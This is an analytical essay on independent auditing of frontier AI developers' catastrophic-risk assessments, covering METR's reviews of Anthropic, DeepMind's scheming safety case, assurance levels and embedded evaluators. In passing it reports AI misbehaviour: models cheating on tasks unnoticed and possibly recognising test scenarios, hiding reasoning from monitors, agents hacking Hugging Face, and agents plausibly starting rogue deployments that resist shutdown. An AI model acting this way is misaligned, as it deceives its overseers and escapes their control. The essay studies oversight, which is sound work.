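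In May 2026, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes later findings that Temu's controls worked poorly, which the company can still contest. For example, Temu penalised individual stores, so a trader who lost one store could keep selling through others. An auditor who only confirmed that Temu had a system of penalties would have missed this. An AI developer could make the same mistake by suspending one of a criminal group's accounts and leaving the rest open. Temu has since agreed to carry out a new risk analysis and measure whether its safeguards work using "reliable metrics", according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*.

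National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties this brings. Under the audit regulation, the first audit report should follow within about a year of that deadline. The duties cover risks such as illegal content, harm to users' wellbeing and threats to public security. They apply to ChatGPT as a service, so the audit won't necessarily examine OpenAI's wider assessment of catastrophic risk.

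### A planned standard for catastrophic risk

A more specific standard may follow. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) describes a plan to add catastrophic-risk controls to an existing AI assurance programme, along with the evidence and tests an independent assessor would use. The CSAI Foundation, a new nonprofit, is running the project.

| Planned dates | Work |
|---|---|
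| June to September 2026 | Write the controls, a catalogue of scenarios and the evidence requirements |
| October to December 2026 | Develop ways to test the controls |
| January to June 2027 | Try them out with AI labs, businesses and cloud providers, and train assessors |
| July to December 2027 | Publish companies' entries in a public register |

This timetable dates from April 2026, and the project may not have kept to it. Even if it has, the pilot assessments won't begin until January 2027, after the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors, so those auditors can't yet rely on the annex as a tested standard.

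The plan's example tests include checks that nobody can bypass human approval, that an emergency shutdown works under pressure, and that monitors detect unexpected behaviour. These would help an auditor test the preventive and detective controls in the water entry. The scenario catalogue might also reveal missing pathways. The tests would be much less useful for checking the severity estimate or the model's contribution to an attack, so an auditor would still need other methods for those.

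### What internal auditors could do

An outside auditor who visits once a year will miss a lot. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that major models are released about every 110 days, or roughly three times between yearly audits. They propose that developers also have internal auditors, who would report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they check.

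Internal auditors could examine the models, the systems around them and the company's decision-making. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and to cost the most, because models and attackers' methods keep changing. Findings about who may approve a release should last longer. A developer could therefore test its filters after every major change and review its approval rules once a year.

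In the water case, internal auditors could compare traffic counts every day, plant test accounts every few months and keep checking the dependency register against payment records. They suit this work because they have continuous access and using them limits how much confidential information outsiders see. An outside auditor is better placed to write an independent list of pathways and challenge the estimate of attempts, since internal auditors may share their colleagues' assumptions.

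The main difficulty with internal auditors is independence, because the company pays them and may be reluctant to hear bad news. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. This helps with expertise and confidentiality, but the outside auditor still has to check the internal team's work before relying on it. For example, if internal auditors had graded 60 filter tests, the outside auditor could regrade 15 chosen at random. If a fifth of the original grades were wrong, the outside auditor would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one error.

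## What have outside reviewers found?

The fullest public record of outside scrutiny comes from METR, which published its first review of an Anthropic risk assessment in October 2025. For each main claim in an assessment, METR judges whether Anthropic supplied enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. METR has often agreed with a claim while criticizing the argument for it. It does not pass or fail the assessment as a whole, so these are reviews rather than audits.

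### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic uses "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that an AI system, acting on its own initiative, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

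METR saw the unredacted report, an internal critique of it, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main concern was that a model might act on a bad goal "instinctually", without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

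Anthropic changed its report in response to an earlier draft of the review, which listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed. This is good evidence that review improves an assessment, though a clearer argument doesn't make the model safer.

METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read the unredacted text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but had two main objections.

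Many of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6's goals used artificial scenarios and staged opportunities to misbehave. METR expected that models could recognise such scenarios as artificial. It also knew of mild misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that the tests had not caught. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic.

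METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a small survey of employees, and METR doubted that it would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic's private answers to METR resolved some issues and raised others. Anthropic said that a scan of its training tasks for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of them, though staff had done a basic check of those by hand. It also disclosed flaws in how it had tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An auditor who finds any error, even one that overstated a model's danger, should likewise be more inclined to expect errors in the developer's other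 work.

### A survey of 16 employees

The survey mattered more in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That section covers the risk that AI could take over research and speed up dangerous developments, including the development of more capable AI. Opus 4.6 already scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to rule out the risk. Instead, it relied mainly on the answers of 16 staff members.

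METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how the survey worked. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

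Five of the 16 first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR said Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

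METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk, so it could catch answers that mistakenly overstated the model's capabilities but not ones that understated them.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and its opening described the survey as one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, as it had found in earlier trials with software developers.

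METR found two gaps in the argument that a better survey would not have closed. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as biology, without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated first. It also considered only full automation, but progress could still accelerate greatly if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction.

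METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied substantially on its own tests of the model and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research.

Anthropic received METR's list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. METR then wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood on April 27 and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The second leaves out the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR advises people to read the first, which is sensible because the second's main findings don't explain how the original report misstated the result.

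### Why a correct rating can still fail

An auditor should fail an assessment like this one even if the rating is right. A developer decides whether to release a model based on the evidence available at the time, which cannot include months of uneventful public use. When Anthropic rated the risk "very low", it lacked some of the evidence that later persuaded METR.

A developer using the same method could also approve a much more dangerous model. Suppose the developer in the water case asks its staff whether the criminals could cut off a region's water with the model's help, and everyone chooses "below 50%". The developer would record the same rating whether the chance was the invented 4 in 1,000 or 40%. At 20 attempts a year, the lower chance means one billion-dollar event about every 50 years, and the higher chance means about two a year.

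Failing a correct rating could mislead the public into thinking the model is dangerous. An auditor can avoid this by reporting separately whether the rating is correct and whether the developer's evidence supports it, as METR did. The auditor should not fill gaps in the developer's evidence and then pass the result, because the developer would learn nothing about its method.

METR marks an issue as "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion, so evidence from elsewhere can reduce a critical issue to a "significant" one. METR acknowledged that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have marked some issues as critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. That scheme suits a review meant to inform the public about risk, but an auditor of the developer's assessment would have to judge the evidence the developer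 submitted.

### Google DeepMind's case against scheming

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a good understanding of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both.

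*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a three-month review of this argument by six people from the nonprofits Arcadia Impact and SaferAI and from City St George's, University of London. The reviewers spent about a day a week on it and worked from public documents, with far less access than METR usually gets. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

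The reviewers praised the safety case for its clear structure and published tests, but could not tell exactly what it covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in it, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

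The reviewers then worked out their own risk pathways and compared them with DeepMind's reasoning. In some pathways, a model weakened the company's defences and a later model exploited the weakness, while in others the model caused the harm directly. Several required no scheming, because an unreliable model with access to important systems could cause severe harm by mistake.

Two accidents supported this point. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, access to a powerful system whose ordinary checks failed was enough to cause the damage, without exceptional stealth.

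The CrowdStrike example is stronger, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could fairly reply that accidents were outside the scope of a case about scheming. But its argument also relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence against that premise, and it suggests that a misaligned model might need to release only one bad update to do similar damage.

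The reviewers also noticed that the safety case included no conditions under which it would expire. Its argument relies on the model lacking the ability to understand its own situation, but DeepMind has commercial reasons to build that ability because it makes a model more useful. The reviewers recommended that a safety case state what behaviour would make it invalid.

### AI agents inside four companies

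In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. The assessment was not tied to one company's document or one model's release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored them.

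METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence as a detective might:

- Means are the harmful actions the agents could carry out.
- Motive is whether they might attempt them.
- Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find and shut it down. It expected their ability to do so to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

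This structure helps an auditor see which part of a conclusion is most likely to change. If a company's reassurance depends mostly on its agents lacking the means, a more capable model could undermine it even if the agents' motives and the company's monitoring stayed the same.

The companies could not veto the joint report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could remove or anonymise their own confidential information, and METR flagged this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant. A company could also leave the project without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies with the most embarrassing findings would have had the most reason to leave, so the four participants may not be typical.

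METR disclosed that its need for the companies' cooperation affected its report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Readers can therefore rely on the report for the general level of risk, but not to choose the safest company.

METR also investigated an actual incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on the six days three investigators spent at OpenAI studying how the agents did it. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

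### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in the autumn. Jurkovic and colleagues carried out the lightweight review on misalignment. After Anthropic commented on it, they made minor changes to the wording and method but did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarized the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

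METR examined automated research in much more depth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic's data on training, computing power and test results from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed staff about models the company had not released. On November 5, METR published a review of the August section and a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

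METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. The figure from Anthropic's own index of test scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

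METR again considered staff estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as a company's rate of progress. This time, it could also compare the estimates with test scores from successive models.

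The scores may exaggerate real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration. That makes it less likely that their expectations produced the finding.

The result weakened part of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the July 15 models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

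Anthropic's threshold is twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. The estimate of 1.9 is just below that, but its confidence interval includes two, so the estimate alone isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that it had. The threshold is meant to give early warning, so a company that acted only when the estimate passed two might act too late. Anthropic's February report considered only full automation, and METR had warned that progress could accelerate well before that.

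ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on the company's own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. He also accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. This is a better reason than embarrassment, but the public still can't judge how much of the missing evidence needed protection.

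### Whether companies act on the findings

A review reduces risk only if it leads to changes. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence of such changes. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings.

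Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. The researchers classed 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding for it.

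Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings, either by fixing a flaw quietly or by publishing the fix without crediting the people who found the problem. Some responses, such as Anthropic's corrections to its draft sabotage report, would not count as safeguards. But an outsider can't use an undocumented fix to judge whether a particular danger remains, and for most of these findings no record of a fix exists.

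Governments did little more. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as drugs, transport and finance, and recommended formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up. In the water case, a reviewer who found a route around the filter would need a named person to close it, a deadline, and a later test to confirm the fix.

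### Weaknesses that recur

The reviewers repeatedly found claims too vague to test. In the first sabotage review, METR could not tell how complex a task had to be before Opus 4 would fail to hide its reasoning. In the second, it noted that Anthropic never said even roughly how much misbehaviour would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. DeepMind caused the same difficulty by not defining "severe harm".

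Evidence about what a model can't do was also weak. METR wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks Opus 4.6 would fail at, so that a success would disprove the prediction. It also wanted stronger attempts to draw out the model's ability to conceal its reasoning, for example by training the model further.

Arguments also depended on assumptions that the developer had not listed. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 covered the risk that the model would sabotage research at other AI companies. METR pointed out that this case would be substantially weaker if another major developer used Claude at scale with poorer safeguards, but Anthropic had not listed this among the conditions that would invalidate its assessment.

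Even the reviewers relied on uneventful public use. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6's sabotage risk if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is useful for a widely used model if someone would notice incidents, but it is not available for models that a company uses only internally, like those that METR's November findings depended on.

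The terms of publication affected how much readers could check:

| Review | Company's control over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | It could redact the review or veto it | Nothing |
| METR on four companies, May 2026 | It could redact its own information or leave unannounced, but not veto the report | Some supporting details |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | It could redact the review or veto it | Nothing |
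| METR on automated research and the pace of development, November 2026 | It could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on it | Most of the evidence METR found most useful |

Anthropic removed the most material from the reviews for which METR had seen the most information. In May, readers could see for themselves why the survey was weak evidence, but in November they had to trust METR's judgement, though METR had much better evidence by then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced even deeper access for METR's staff, which could widen the gap between what METR sees and what readers can check unless Anthropic also publishes more.

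Reviews also arrive late. Anthropic's August report describes the models it had on July 15, and METR published its two reviews of the report 97 and 113 days after that date. By the time METR publicly agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, Anthropic had finished training two newer models.

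## How much confidence can an audit give?

Auditors in other industries usually offer one of two degrees of confidence. For "limited assurance", the auditor mostly asks questions and compares figures, then reports finding no sign that the claim is wrong. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor tests enough evidence to state that the claim is right. The EU requires reasonable assurance for audits under the Digital Services Act.

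The difference matters most when a report is clean. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 100 claims contained an error, and the auditor found 90% of the errors, so 9% of the clean reports were wrong. If an auditor giving limited assurance found only 30%, 35 of the 85 clean reports (41%) would be wrong.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for developers of the most capable AI. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and accept fewer of its claims without checking them. The costs below are rough estimates, and the last column gives the paper's assessment as of January 2026.

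| Level | Scope and length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system; a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices; months | Some of the models' internals; safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | The sampled areas are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
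| AAL-3, high | Everything the company does; several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously | Tamper-evident logs, checks on computer chips, unannounced inspections by several teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

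In an AAL-1 audit of the water developer, the auditor might spend three weeks on its public product. The auditor could test whether the filters stop standard attacks, but would accept the developer's list of access routes. If contractors had a route without filters, as they did at Anthropic, the auditor would probably miss it. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other industries.

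At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests, examine the model with its safeguards removed, and confirm that customers use the same model. These checks can reveal sloppy work or selective reporting of good results, but the auditor would find the contractors' route only if the sample included it. An AAL-3 auditor could examine every route and search the records of computing power for systems missing from the developer's list. To hide a major system, the developer would probably have to corrupt the monitoring, which an AAL-4 audit should detect. Brundage and colleagues drew on arms-control verification for AAL-4, and think governments may eventually need it to check compliance with an AI agreement between the United States and China.

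"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a baseline for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. AAL-1 is a low baseline for catastrophic risk because much of an assessment entry concerns the whole company, including its contractors, exempt customers and release decisions. An AAL-1 auditor could support a claim about one filter but hardly a residual-risk rating.

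### Access and embedded evaluators

An auditor can't reach the higher levels without enough access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

The time investigators have can affect the evidence they get, as it did in the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they hacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Even with the extra time, they could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were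 often unreliable.

That investigation was an early embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, usually while working in the company's offices. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production. METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

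In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators on site to find it easier to investigate surprises. The company can also protect its secrets better by controlling the building and the equipment, but evaluators on site will see more secrets, some by accident.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An AI developer should therefore list its evaluators in its dependency register, along with what each can read.

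### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was redacted.

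METR has the highest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

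A rule that requires the company's approval before a review is published makes favourable reviews less informative. Suppose ten evaluators each examined a safeguard, two found serious faults, and the company approved only the favourable reports. The public would see eight favourable reviews and might reasonably conclude that nobody had found a problem. Anthropic could reduce this risk by publishing a list of every review it commissions, including any it doesn't approve.

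METR's own terms come fairly close to what Charnock and colleagues recommended in September:

| Question | Recommendation | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of employees who assess similar risks, or of senior alignment researchers; the company gives reasons for any refusal | Roughly equal to that of the risk-assessment teams, with three exclusions |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing, as Anthropic's chief executive promised |
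| Publication | Detailed public reports at least every quarter | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto |
| Redactions | Narrow; the evaluator indicates whether they are material | Narrow; METR can question them publicly |

In the water case, the exclusion of customer data would be the most serious limit. Without access to customers' accounts, evaluators could not check directly whether the misuse team had suspended the criminals' account in time. They would have to plant test accounts or rely on the developer's summaries.

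Charnock and colleagues also want a senior employee to be formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. The Belfer Center researchers found that most adverse findings received no specific public response, a problem these rules would address.

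The most obvious weakness is the size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none, but notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive and hoped that such access would become standard.

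Krell is right about coverage, but how much it matters depends on how common the failure is that evaluators are looking for. Suppose they can examine a random 600 of the 3,000 safety decisions a company makes in a year (both figures are invented). If staff skipped a required test in 20 of those 3,000 decisions, the evaluators would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If staff skipped it only once, the chance would be 20%. A small team can therefore find common failures, as METR's one employee did in March, but not finding a rare one would be weak evidence that none exists.

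The arrangement is probably closest to AAL-2 in Brundage and colleagues' terms. It is ongoing, as an AAL-3 audit would be, but METR has neither full access to the models nor the authority to examine everything.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Under Anthropic's published criteria, its evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They should also be independent, meaning they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

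Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator shows how difficult that is. In September, it chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology.

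METR doesn't have the same financial conflict because it relies on donations. Its *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR could therefore publish a finding that upset a company without losing a fee, but the company could then refuse it further access.

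Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by their findings in the Hugging Face investigation, but said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

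Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. They would also separate auditing from consulting. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. That threshold may have to be higher for AI because there are few leading developers.

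Even a fixed fee leaves a problem, because the auditor may hope that the client will hire it again. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them directly dependent on the companies they audit. The White House accord's signatories must hire their auditors by the same deadline, so the first contracts will probably come too early to benefit.

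The companies also choose their auditors. Under the Digital Services Act, X hired a different auditor after FTI reached negative conclusions, and an AI company could do the same. If developers paid into a common fund and a public body assigned the auditors, no developer could replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. The public body would need enough expertise to choose well.

Publication rights have caused the most open disagreement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had evolved, according to one of them.

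Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

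An OpenAI pilot over the summer had less open terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to this arrangement and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more transparency in future.

The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk, so the companies have a real interest in protecting it. They have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second rule would reduce leaks but also shrink a small pool of experts and make it harder to compare companies. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter by evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and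 protection from retaliation.

A reasonable compromise is for the company to remove sensitive details and for the evaluator to say which conclusions depend on them. Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count a refusal of access against the company if the company doesn't adequately justify it.

### When a conclusion expires

METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI assessed the monitoring system as it existed on and before July 21, 2026. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, and the public summary appeared on October 22, 93 days after the cut-off. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. A reader in October therefore had good evidence about the July system but had to rely on OpenAI's word about the current one.

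Like an estimate of residual risk, an audit conclusion applies only to the version of the system the auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a company keeps the same model but changes what surrounds it, for example by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or routing some customers' requests differently. Any of these changes could invalidate a conclusion about the water attack.

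If a system had a 5% chance each week of changing in a way that matters, the version the auditor examined would have a 51% chance of still being in use after three months and a 7% chance after a year. An annual audit would therefore very likely be out of date before the next one.

Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of checks to the speed of change. Auditors might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that change constantly. For the water entry, the developer and auditor could agree on triggers like these:

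| Change | Conclusion in doubt | New check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | How much help criminals get, and how much of it the filters block | Repeat the capability tests; test the filters together |
| A tool that lets the model run commands on a network | The list of harm pathways | Look for new pathways; test the limits on the tool |
| A change to either filter | The share of attempts that pass | Retest both filters together |
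| A new access route or group of exempt customers | The filters cover every route | Compare traffic counts and inspect the settings |
| A new identity firm | Only genuine security firms get the weaker filter | Ask both companies who reviews doubtful matches |
| A successful attack or a newly published jailbreak | The controls that failed | Investigate, then look for the same weakness elsewhere |

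The auditor would not have to repeat the whole audit each time. A new identity firm, for example, doesn't affect how long a hospital can manage without water.

Deciding when a small change is big enough to matter is harder, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on this for AI. The developer's tolerance can provide an answer. In the invented example, 6.4% of attempts pass the improved filters, and the tolerance allows about 6.7%. A rise of 0.3 percentage points since the last audit should therefore trigger a new check, whether it comes from one large change or ten small ones. Without a tolerance, a developer could describe each of the ten small changes as too minor to report.

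Conclusions need an expiry date as well as triggers, because the risk can change while the developer's system stays the same. The criminals may learn a better technique, or a utility may lose the staff who could run its pumps by hand, and the developer's records would not show either change.

### Whether a partial audit is better than none

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control over AI. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. An auditor who certified the score would reassure the public more than the science justifies.

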